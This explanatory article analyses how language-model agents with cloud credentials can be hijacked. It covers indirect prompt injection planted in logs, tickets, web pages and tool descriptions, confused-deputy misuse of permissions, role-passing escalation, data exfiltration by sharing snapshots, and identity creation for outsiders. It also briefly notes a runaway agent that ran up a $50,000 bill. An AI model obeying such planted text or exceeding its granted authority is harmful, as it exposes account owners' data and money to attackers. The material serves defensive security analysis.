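# Security risks when language models control tools that provision cloud resources

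## How a language model comes to control a cloud account

Companies now connect large language models to tools that provision cloud resources. These tools rent servers, create storage, change databases and grant access rights in an account with a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it calls tools, reads their results and decides the next step. Cloud agents investigate outages, write infrastructure code and make routine changes that engineers used to make by hand.

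The security problem comes from what the agents read while they work. An agent that investigates a fault reads logs, tickets and web pages, and outsiders write some of that text. If the model follows an outsider's instructions, the agent may use its legitimate permissions to create resources that nobody authorised or to send data out of the account. Judging that risk requires knowing how a cloud account works and how a model that only produces text can change anything in one.

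### Accounts, identities and permissions

A cloud account holds everything that a customer rents from a provider and collects the charges on one bill. (Google Cloud's nearest equivalent is a project, and Azure's is a subscription.) The rented items are called cloud resources, and they include servers, storage buckets for files, databases and functions (small programs that the provider runs on demand). To create or change a resource, the customer's software sends a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), naming an operation and its details, and the provider's systems carry it out automatically, often within seconds. The web console, the command-line program and infrastructure tools such as Terraform, which creates resources from a text file that describes them, all make the same kind of API call. By AWS's count, its own API has more than 15,000 operations, including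 ones that delete a database or change who may read it.

Identity and access management (IAM), the provider's system of users, roles and policies, determines which calls succeed. A user usually stands for a person. A role is an identity that a person, program or server takes on for a limited time. A credential, such as a secret key or a short-lived token, proves to the provider which identity is calling. Policies set out what each identity may do, using statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under certain conditions. Most actions share a name with an API operation, though AWS's reference tables show that a single operation can require more than one permission. On AWS, a request fails unless some policy allows it and no policy denies it.

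A cloud policy can give an assistant fewer permissions than the person it acts for. A sample policy in AWS's *User permissions* lets a person perform any operation on virtual servers. When Amazon Q, an AWS assistant, makes a call for that person, a condition on how the call arrived limits it to listing the servers.

Identity and access management (IAM) checks who is calling, what the call would do and which resource it would touch, but not why the call was made. A call with a valid credential and a matching permission goes through whether it came from an engineer, a script or a model. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. However, AWS reports that coding agents tend to write IAM policies far broader than necessary when they build infrastructure.

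### How a model acts

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around the model carries out the actions, because the model has no network connection or credentials of its own.

That program sends the model text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The model writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and values for its arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the program runs the matching code with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead of another call, or when the program reaches its step limit.

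The model never needs to see the credential, and keeping it out of the text the model reads prevents the model from repeating it. This does not limit what the credential can do, because the program will use it for any call the model writes unless a separate check stops that call.

Tools vary widely in what they let a model do. A narrow one might restart a single named server, while AWS's call_aws tool can run any AWS API operation with the user's existing credentials. A companion tool, run_script, takes a short Python program from the model and runs it on AWS's servers, so one step can chain several API calls and combine their results. The script has the user's permissions but no network access.

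Developers once had to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, removed most of that work. A company packages its tools as an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can connect, fetch the list of tools and call them. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro can all use AWS's server this way.

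### One request, from sentence to bill

Suppose a developer types "create a small test server" to a coding agent on a laptop, with AWS's MCP server connected. The model has to fill in the region, operating system, size, network and even the number of machines. It may first write a few read-only calls to list the account's networks and available system images, and the MCP server returns each result as text. The model then writes a call to call_aws with the operation that launches servers and its arguments, perhaps one machine of the small type t3.micro, a current Linux image, the default network and a tag with the word "test".

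At this point the coding agent may show the call to the developer and wait for approval. In AWS's demonstration, Claude Code asked permission even to search the documentation. Once the developer agrees, a proxy program on the laptop authenticates the request with the developer's own AWS credentials and forwards it to the MCP server, which makes the API call. AWS verifies the credentials and then evaluates the policies. Launching a server touches several resources, including the machine, its disk and its network interface, and AWS returns an error unless the policies allow the action on each. The model receives the error as text and may report the failure or try a different call.

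If the policies do allow it, AWS starts a virtual machine on one of its physical computers and returns an identifier with the status "pending". The model writes another call to check the status, receives "running", and writes to the developer that the server is ready. CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, now has an entry for the launch. The API call contained only an operation and its arguments, with nothing to show that a person had asked for a small machine for a test.

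AWS charges for the machine from when it starts until someone stops or deletes it, and for the disk as long as it exists. It also charges for data transfer, but not for the MCP server itself. A machine this small costs around a cent an hour, so a forgotten one adds little to the bill. But the type and number of machines are arguments to the operation. With different values, the same operation can rent a fleet of machines with graphics processors, each at thousands of times the price, if the policies and the account's quotas (the provider's limits on how much a customer may run) permit it.

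### Which agents have this access in 2026

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents for network and cloud operations by autonomy. The least autonomous only retrieve information, the next recommend or draft changes, and the most autonomous apply changes and verify the results without a person. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for using agents to read and diagnose systems, and much weaker evidence for using them to change configurations or run closed-loop operations. Commercial products now exist at most of these levels, and a customer's settings can raise or lower the same product's level.

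Gemini Cloud Assist, the assistant in Google Cloud's console, works under two identities. In a chat, it has only the permissions of the person using it, and it needs that person's explicit consent to change a resource. The audit log attributes its actions in a chat to that person, as if they had acted directly. For many requests to create something, the assistant instead gives the person a command or a Terraform snippet to copy and run, as Google Cloud's guide to the chat panel describes. A background version investigates alerts and unusual costs with nobody present. It has its own identity, which by default can read only telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself. An administrator must grant any further permissions.

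Amazon Q also acts with the permissions of whoever is using it, and administrators can limit which of those permissions the assistant can use or stop it from taking any actions. AWS is splitting up the product. The console chat about resources has moved to a newer product, the AWS assistant, according to AWS's *Chatting about your resources with Amazon Q Developer*. The Amazon Q name remains in chat applications, where channel members can run AWS commands, start functions and open support cases, according to AWS's *Performing actions using Amazon Q Developer in chat applications*. AWS will end support for the Amazon Q plugins for programmers on April 30, 2027 and is directing customers to Kiro.

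Operations agents are meant to fix faults as well as explain them. Until August 2026, AWS's DevOps Agent could open tickets and support cases but had no tools that changed a customer's resources, and AWS listed this limit among its protections against malicious instructions. An update on August 25 added write access. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the agent on two staged network faults. For one, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, waited for a click on "Approve", and restored the connection. The other required a change to a firewall rule, which the product blocked because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions.

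AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for the agent's role in this feature, allows every action on every resource except in the services that manage identities, credentials, accounts and resource sharing. AWS describes the role as a ceiling on the agent's permissions. For each change that an operator approves, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation and those resources. The agent refuses some operations even with approval, including deletions and any launch that would give an IAM role to a new server or function, since the new resource could then act with permissions that the agent lacks. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reported that AWS released a successor, AWS Ops Agent, in December 2026.

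Microsoft gives customers more freedom to let an agent act without a person's involvement. Its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running) has its own identity, which starts with read access only. Once an administrator grants it a stronger role, the agent can run any Azure command that the role permits, and Microsoft's examples include a command that assigns roles to other identities. The product blocks deletions and every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, but it does not block the creation of resources. If the agent's identity lacks a permission, an administrator can authorise the agent to use the administrator's own permissions for a single operation. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its normal identity.

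Whether anyone has to approve a change depends on the agent's run mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes the change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Review is the default for the agent as a whole, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which start without a person, default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but the customer has to select it for those automations. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds a separate control, the agent can send an email, post to a Teams channel or query an outside data source without approval. The agent could therefore exfiltrate data (move it to someone not entitled to it) by email without changing any cloud resource.

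Coding agents often need no special product to control a cloud account. Claude Code or Kiro can run commands on a developer's computer, and if the provider's command-line program is installed there, the agent can use it with whatever credentials the developer has stored. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that the agent has permissions because of where it runs, whether or not the task needs them. Coding agents commonly ask for approval before running a command, but commonly let the user turn this off. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a safer setup for Kiro, in which the agent normally works under a read-only role and takes on a more powerful one only when a task needs it. The guide treats written instructions, such as telling the model not to change anything, as a way to reduce mistakes and not as a defence, since a model may ignore them.

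When an agent connects through MCP, the user may give consent only once, at the start. With one of the sign-in methods for AWS's server, the user approves an authorisation request in a browser, AWS issues access tokens, and the agent then acts on the user's behalf. After that, only the agent program can prompt the user to approve individual calls. Administrators can tell agent and human apart because AWS marks each call that passes through its own MCP servers. A policy can therefore let a person delete files but block AWS's server from doing so. A server that a customer runs independently adds this mark only if its developer writes the code for it, and without the mark IAM cannot distinguish the agent's calls from its owner's. AWS IAM for Agents, which the company announced in December 2026, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security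 top of mind* (2026).

### Prompt injection and the routes it takes

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An attacker can use prompt injection to request something as ordinary as a new server, which need not break any safety rule. The request is harmful because it comes from the attacker.

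The injection is direct when the attacker addresses the agent in person. This requires access to the agent, so the attacker is likely to be an insider, or someone who has got into a chat channel where the agent takes requests. It is indirect when the text arrives in data that the model reads in the course of some other task. An indirect attacker needs no account and no password, only a place to write where the agent will later look. Cloud agents look in many such places:

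- **Logs and other telemetry.** Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) define metrics as numerical measurements, such as processor use, logs as detailed records of events, and traces as the path of one request through a system. Logs are the most exposed, since they are largely text and often contain what a visitor sent. A web server typically records the address that a visitor requested, and a login service may record the username that someone typed.
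- **Tickets and alerts.** Customers and members of the public write support tickets, and a ticket or an alert can start an investigation automatically.
- **Code repositories.** Agents read documentation, comments and bug reports in repositories, and on a public project anyone can usually file a bug report.
- **Web pages.** AWS warns that any page its DevOps Agent retrieves could try to manipulate the agent, even one from an address that the customer has approved.
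- **Tool descriptions.** An MCP server's descriptions of its tools enter the model's text when the agent connects, before it has called anything. Whoever writes or alters them can address the model directly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count control over tool descriptions as an attacker capability in its own right.

Resource tags, the short labels that customers attach to servers and storage, belong on the list too. Usually only people with some access to the account can write them, so an insider with limited permissions could use them to influence an agent that has greater permissions.

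AWS's documentation for DevOps Agent makes customers responsible for ensuring that the data sources they connect contain trustworthy data. That requirement is reasonable for a private wiki but nearly impossible to meet for a public website's logs, because they record what strangers send.

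## Why planted text can become an action in the cloud, and what each added tool changes

A stranger with no permissions in a cloud account can still plant text in a server's log. The text becomes an action when an agent reads the log and uses its own permissions for the stranger's purpose. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

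### The confused deputy

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to the directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

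Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The obvious patches were inadequate because a ban on writing to the system directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file's name would have missed the next sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, single references that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. A customer would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

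An agent with cloud credentials has a harder version of the compiler's problem. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, describes the traditional problem as ambiguity about whose authority the deputy is using, and the agent's problem as ambiguity about what its principal (the person whose authority it uses) intended. Tymshare's programmers knew which write was for the customer and which was for the statistics, and only lacked a way to express it. Developers can't write that distinction into a language model as directly, because their instructions, the user's request and the contents of the log all reach the model as text, and it infers from them what to do next.

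Capabilities would still help, because an agent that holds a reference to only one server cannot delete a different one, whatever text it reads. They help less when the user's task involves the same resource the attacker wants. For example, an agent that backs up a database must have permission to copy it, so the planted text only needs to change where the copy goes.

The attacker needs little technical knowledge. *Silent Egress* points out that an attacker who works through a model never has to specify a request or know the format of its arguments. The model turns a plain-language instruction into a tool call, just as it does for a developer who asks for a small test server.

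### Why ordinary account checks pass

Complete mediation, a computer security principle from the 1970s, requires a system to check every access to every object. Cloud providers come close to following it, since IAM evaluates each API call. But the principle also requires reliably identifying the source of every request, and IAM identifies only the agent's credential, even when a stranger's text prompted the call.

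Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that acts outside its task because of something it read in ordinary work, although the user's account and the agent's tool settings permit every individual action. The attacker does not steal a password or bypass any access control. Li's example is set in a supercomputing centre, where researchers share a machine and submit jobs to a scheduler. A user who belongs to two projects asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in one of them, and a poisoned log leads the agent to read the other project's files or launch an unrelated job. The agent has gone beyond the debugging task, but the operating system and the scheduler record only permitted activity by that user, and the centre's systems have no record of the limits that the task implied.

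Li goes through the usual controls to see what each one misses:

- Authentication confirms who the user is, but cannot tell whether an action began with the user's request or with injected text.
- File permissions show what the account may open, but not whether those files belong to the current task.
- Quotas and accounting attribute computing time to an account, whether the user asked for the work or a poisoned log prompted it.
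- A log of the agent's own actions shows what it did, but not whether the action followed from the task.

This position paper reports no attack rates. Its argument rests on what the controls are built to record, and it applies to cloud accounts because IAM does not check a call's purpose either. Li adds that an agent cannot simply ignore untrusted text, because the output of a failed job contains the evidence needed to repair it.

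*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes the confused deputy from token theft and privilege escalation. A thief who copies an agent's token uses it from a different context, which a defender may be able to detect. In privilege escalation, injected text leads the agent to acquire or use permissions beyond those its task requires. A confused deputy may serve the attacker's goal without a change of context or extra permissions, by making its usual kind of call with its usual credential.

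A check that could catch such a call would need more information than IAM has. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the same action can be legitimate or a breach depending on whose instruction caused it. For example, the same instruction to delete a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage. They propose four conditions that must all hold at every step. The agent must be pursuing an objective the user authorised, the action must serve that objective, the instruction must come from an authenticated source, and the flow of information must respect permission boundaries. Suppose an agent is investigating a slow database, and a line in the log leads it to share the data with an outside account. The instruction came from an unauthenticated source, the action does not serve the investigation, and the data crosses a boundary. Siu and colleagues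 define indirect prompt injection as the combination of the first two failures.

Checking the four conditions requires knowing which text caused the model to write a particular call. Siu and colleagues describe functions that would identify this text, but as idealised requirements that may have no perfect implementation. Their framework is therefore more useful for explaining why existing checks fail than for replacing them.

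### How agents come to hold too much authority

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on the authority it holds, and agents often hold more than anyone meant to give them. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, analyses agents hosted in the cloud. The paper assumes well-meaning but fallible agents and infrastructure that works as designed, so the risks come from how the parts fit together. It names six classes of risk, which often compound:

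- **Capability–intent mismatch.** Someone grants a tool that does more than the job needs. A coding agent gets a general command line to review a few files, for example.
- **Ambient authority leakage.** An agent in a container (an isolated package for running software) may use AWS credentials that happen to be there while it processes an untrusted repository.
- **Indirect secret exposure.** A secret escapes through a by-product of the work, such as an error log containing a key, although the agent never repeats it in an answer.
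- **State persistence.** The agent changes a file, a configuration or an account, and the change affects later operations after the agent has finished.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted text leads directly to tool calls.
- **Composition and chaining.** Several calls that are harmless one by one produce harm together.

Ambient authority is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any list of tools. A reviewer who reads the agent's configuration may see one tool that runs tests, but the tests run on a machine with a stored credential, so the agent can do whatever the credential allows.

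In a small experiment, Goel gave five tools to an agent running GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and ran it ten times in each of four staged situations. The agent accessed secrets in every run when they were present in its environment, and in none after Goel removed them. Filtering the text was much less effective. The agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs without a filter and 50% with one. Ten runs per situation with a single model are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But the contrast fits the theory, since an absent secret cannot leak, while a filter has to recognise hostile text among the material the task requires.

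CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems companies use to test and release software, can widen an agent's authority further because they often hold production credentials. An agent running in a tightly confined container may still be able to start a pipeline. If it can also edit the scripts that the pipeline runs, Goel notes, it can indirectly use the pipeline's much broader permissions.

### Choosing the tools and checking the calls

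Developers commonly limit an agent by choosing which tools to give it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which checks whether a specific call with specific arguments is allowed. The paper's audit found that three widely used developer toolkits gate tools by default but do not check each call's argument values.

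Capability gating determines whether the model has access to the tool that launches servers. If it does, the model writes the machine type, the number of machines, the network and the identity to attach. The software usually checks that these arguments have the right form. For instance, the number of machines must be a whole number, but a request for 500 meets that requirement as well as a request for one. If the program treats a well-formed call as an authorised one, the model has in effect supplied both the action and the permission for it. Mellafe Zuvic identifies this as the classic confused-deputy pattern.

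Per-call authorization checks each call's arguments against rules that the model cannot influence. Mellafe Zuvic requires this because a model that writes or expands its own rules can corrupt them along with the call. A rule might allow one machine of a small type in one region, with no identity attached, and it would still apply if planted text changed the model's request.

IAM authorizes each call, and its policies can restrict some arguments through conditions. However, those policies usually cover everything an identity will ever need, while a task needs only a small part of that. An agent that sometimes has a legitimate reason to launch large machines needs a policy that permits them, and that permission remains in force when the agent is only reading logs.

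*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the decision whether to allow an action should be made at the moment of the tool call. It describes two networks that meet there. One traces authority from the human user, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the tool. The other traces where information came from and where it can flow. A log service belongs to both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers write some of its contents. A sound decision would consider both networks together.

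Checking each call correctly does not by itself limit the combined effect of many calls. A rule that allows one small server per call also allows a thousand of them over a thousand calls, unless the system also tracks the total. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Why provisioning differs from other tools

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) explains that tools let prompt manipulation cause wrong actions, not just wrong text. Provisioning tools add a further risk because they can create resources that act on their own.

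Code running on a server or in a function often needs to call the provider's API, so the customer attaches an identity to the new resource. AWS calls this passing a role. Ending the agent's session does not stop the server, so the application on it can keep getting temporary credentials for the role whenever it needs them, long after the person or agent that launched the server has gone.

The attached role can also have rights that the creator lacks. AWS gives the example of a user, Alice, who isn't allowed to perform any action in its file storage service. If Alice can pass a service a role that allows storage actions, the service can perform them on her behalf. AWS guards against this by requiring a separate permission, PassRole, which administrators can restrict to approved roles and services. If a loosely written policy lets an agent pass any role, the agent can indirectly use every role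 that the service is able to take on. This may also be hard for investigators to spot, because passing a role leaves no log entry of its own and they have to look inside the entry for the resource's creation.

On Google Cloud, an omission can have a similar effect. If nobody specifies an identity for a new virtual machine, it can automatically use the project's default service account (a non-human identity). Depending on the organisation's settings, Google Cloud may have given that account the Editor role, which can read and modify every resource in the project. An agent that leaves out one argument may therefore give a machine these rights unintentionally. Google Cloud advises customers to turn off the automatic grant of this role. Google Cloud also normally requires users to have permission to act as an identity before they attach it to a resource. In the past, however, it exempted certain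 services, which may have given their users what it calls "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

One identity can also give access to others. A service account in one project may have permission to impersonate one in a second project, which may in turn impersonate one in a third. Google Cloud warns that a user can move along such a chain and gain permissions at each step. Administrators may have had a good reason to create each link, but no single policy shows the whole chain.

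### Data can leave without a download

Provisioning includes changing a resource's settings, some of which determine who outside the account can read it. A customer can share a disk snapshot (a stored copy of a disk) with another account, open a storage bucket to outsiders or create a link that works without a login. MITRE ATT&CK's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes this kind of data theft. Intruders have made backups of cloud machines and transferred them to separate accounts. The copying can happen inside the provider's network, so a defender watching for large transfers to the outside may see nothing unusual.

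CloudTrail records the change of settings. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists the relevant entries, including changes to a snapshot's sharing and to a bucket's policy. AWS does not log reads of individual stored files by default, so a defender may have a record of when the data became available but not of who took it. The sharing change may also look routine in the log, since companies often share snapshots and buckets with partners.

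### Measuring how far the damage could spread

Engineers call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, reports that some researchers treat it as all the resources an identity can reach in a map of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) limits it to what one mistake or compromise can reach before a person or system has to make a new authorization decision. An agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and on any services that will act for it, and a warning in the prompt removes none of these.

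An agent that can provision resources can do more damage than a list of its own permissions shows. For example, the agent might have permission to create functions and permission to pass roles. Neither permission alone lets it read customer data, but together they give it access to whatever the available roles can read.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when agents delegate work in a chain, the maximum blast radius never grows along the chain. It gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent a budget that its actions use up. The proof requires every delegate to receive no more permissions than the agent above it, which ordinary cloud accounts do not guarantee. If a new server's role has permissions that its creator lacks, the guarantee no longer holds.

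### One planted sentence and four agents

Suppose a visitor to a company's website plants a sentence in the server's log, telling whoever reads it to send the customer database to an outside party and make sure that party can return for more. Four assistants, each with more power than the last, read the log, and in each case the model follows the instruction.

If an engineer pastes the log into a conversation with a chat-only model, which has no tools, the worst the model can do is mislead the engineer, perhaps by recommending a command that would expose the database. The command has no effect unless the engineer runs it.

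An agent with read tools can itself query the database, but it also needs an outbound channel to send the data outside. A tool that fetches web pages can be one. Fetching a page counts as reading, but it sends a request to a server that someone else runs, and the model can put data in the address it writes. *Silent Egress* is about this kind of leak. The amount leaked is likely to be limited, because all of it has to pass through the text that the model handles. Without an outbound channel, the data may still end up in a ticket or report that too many people can read.

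If the agent can also create and configure resources, it can back up the database and share the backup with the outsider's account. None of the data passes through the model, so the size of the database hardly matters. If the agent is allowed to pass roles, it can also start a server with access to data that the agent could not read. The server keeps running after the conversation ends.

An agent that can also create identities can carry out the sentence's second request directly by making a user or role for the outsider, who then no longer needs the agent or the log. According to AWS, a person who can create a role and attach any policy to it can escalate their own permissions, and the same is true of an agent. In the worst case, the outsider gains control of the whole account.

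| Assistant | Worst outcome | Can the owner undo it? | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model | Bad advice that a person follows | Yes, if nobody has acted on it | The person reading the answer |
| Agent with read tools | Disclosure of data that the agent can read | No, once the data has left | Possibly nobody, since default logs omit reads of stored files |
| Agent that can also create resources | Disclosure of whole databases, including data beyond the agent's own rights, and servers that keep running | In part: the owner can delete servers and end sharing, but cannot recall copies or recover spending | Anyone who reviews the log of changes, or whoever pays the bill |
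| Agent that can also create identities | Lasting outside control of the account | Only after finding every identity and credential that the outsider gained | Someone watching for new identities; later activity comes from valid ones |

The last row is hard to undo partly because some temporary credentials may stay valid for their full lifetime even after the owner deactivates the original account's keys, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's summary of another MITRE technique. Google Cloud adds that investigators may be unable to trace actions taken through a service account to the person behind them.

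How much more an agent can do from one row to the next depends largely on configuration. A policy that lets an agent create resources may or may not let it pass roles, and an agent that can create identities may face a limit on what those identities can do. For example, AWS's DevOps Agent will not attach roles to new servers, which closes one of the routes in the third row.

### A rough relation for expected loss

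The comparison can be put as simple arithmetic. Let A be the set of actions that an agent's permissions allow. For each action a, let p(a) be the chance that planted text triggers it over some period, and c(a) its cost. Then the expected loss is

L = Σ p(a) × c(a), summed over every action a in A.

Suppose an agent can restart a server and share a database with an outside account. In a given month, planted text has a 1% chance of triggering a restart, which costs $500, and a 0.01% chance of triggering the sharing, which costs $2 million. The expected monthly loss is $5 from restarts and $200 from sharing. A better model that halves both chances would reduce the loss by $102.50, while removing the permission to share the database would reduce it by $200 without any improvement in the model. A very rare action can account for most of the expected loss, so a low rate of successful attacks does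 not by itself make an agent safe.

Each added tool adds at least one term to the sum, and a general tool such as call_aws adds as many as the user's permissions allow.

*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) uses a related sum for credentials that pass from a root identity down to many services. Each term is the chance that an attacker compromises an identity multiplied by the total importance of all the services reachable from it. Identities with a high chance of compromise should therefore control little of value. An agent that reads strangers' text all day is more likely to be compromised than most identities in an account.

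The simple relation leaves out several things that matter in the cloud:

**Chained actions.** The relation assigns each action a fixed amount of harm, but the harm from creating a function depends on which roles the agent can pass to it. Reading a secret and fetching a web page may each be harmless alone but do great harm when combined. The sum over reachable services partly accounts for this by including services further along the chain, but it requires an accurate map of permissions, which changes with each new resource.

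If two routes lead to the same database, the relation counts its loss twice. For two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the sum is 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. The error is small when the chances are small, and larger when they are high or when one event opens both routes.

Many agents may run the same model and read the same planted text, so their failures can be correlated. Suppose a company has 100 agents, each guarding separate data and each with a 1% chance of obeying the planted text. The expected number of failures is one whether or not they are correlated. If the failures are independent, the company will probably suffer one or two and will almost never lose all its data. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance that all 100 agents fail together, which the company might not survive.

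The chance p(a) can change because an attacker can rewrite the text and try again, and has the most reason to do so where the reward is largest. Rates measured in one setting are also hard to apply to another. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, some models attempted the unauthorised action every time and one never did.

How harm is measured matters as much as the probabilities. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores a proposed repair by multiplying each service's share of traffic by the chance that the repair degrades it, then adding the results for all services within three steps of the target. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take more than 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. This suits outages, which the score was built to predict. But sharing a database with a stranger would score zero if it caused no slowdowns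 or errors, as might happen.

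## What makes unauthorised resources and stolen data serious breaches

Estimating expected loss requires a measure of the harm from each action, and these harms differ in kind as well as size. An engineer can ignore bad advice, but correcting a model's answer does not shut down a server it has already started for an outsider or retrieve a database that has been copied.

### What counts as a breach

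The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its basic security definitions from federal law. Information has confidentiality if only people entitled to it can read it, integrity if nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability if the people who need it can get it reliably and on time. An event is an incident, even before it does any damage, if it endangers any of these properties without lawful authority or violates a security policy.

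NIST uses the word "breach" only for personal information. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, says a breach occurs when an outsider gets access to such information or an authorised user accesses it for an unauthorised purpose. The catalogue defines a user as a person or a process acting on a person's behalf, so an agent counts as a user. An agent that reads customer records because of an instruction planted in a log therefore appears to meet the definition of a breach, even though IAM allowed every call.

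The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition covers accidents as well as crimes, so an incident can qualify even if nobody stole a password. A chatbot's wrong answer does not normally meet the definition unless it reveals personal data to someone not entitled to see it.

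How bad a breach is depends on further questions: whether the outsider keeps access, whether the owner can reverse the harm, how much money it costs and whether the law requires the owner to tell anyone. The answers differ for three things a hijacked agent might leave behind:

| Test | Unauthorised server | New access key in an outsider's hands | Database copied to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
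| Confidentiality | Lost if the server's role can read private data and someone uses it | Lost once the holder reads something private | Lost |
| Integrity | The account's configuration has changed; data is at risk if the role can write | At risk for everything the key can change | The original is intact |
| Availability | The owner's own servers may fail to start if this one uses up the quota | At risk if the key can delete things | Unaffected |
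| Lasting access | Until someone stops the server | Until someone deactivates the key | The outsider needs no further access |
| Can the owner reverse it? | The server, yes; the spending and any disclosure, no | Future use, yes; past use, no | No |
| Money | Grows by the hour | Nothing until the holder spends | Little on the cloud bill; more for investigation and legal work |
| Duty to notify under the GDPR | Only if it affects personal data | If someone may have used it to reach personal data | Usually, if it contains personal data |

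The access key does the least visible damage. Creating one is free and doesn't slow anything down, so a monitor that watches for outages would miss it. But a long-term AWS key doesn't expire, so its holder can come back months later, and AWS's default logs may not show which files they read.

That gap in the records matters because of the GDPR's deadline. A company that controls personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned, unless encryption makes the data unreadable to whoever has it. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

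The server is the hardest of the three to classify. If it has no role attached and holds no data, the only harm may be financial. An agent can cause that harm without an attacker, as one runaway agent did when it ran up a $50,000 bill. If the same type of server has a powerful role attached, it can lead to both of the other outcomes.

### Scoring a flaw with CVSS

Security teams usually rank flaws in products with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, describes the base score as a measure of qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. A flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173), which let outsiders watch other customers' sessions, shows how the scoring works and where it fits agents badly.

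Microsoft gave the flaw 8.6, according to MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, and CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-32173* (2026) lists both scores. The two organisations agreed on seven of the eight inputs, each of which has a fixed weight:

| Input | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over a network | 0.85 |
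| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| Participation by another person | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first four give a sub-score for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three combine into a base figure for the damage:

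Base impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

The eighth input is scope, on which Microsoft and NIST disagreed. Scope is unchanged if the harm stays within the flawed component or the same security authority, and changed if it reaches components that another authority protects. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives a different formula for each case.

With scope unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

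Score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**

With scope changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993

Score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, which rounds up to **8.6**

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so 8.510 becomes 8.6 and not 8.5. Both formulas also cap the result at 10.

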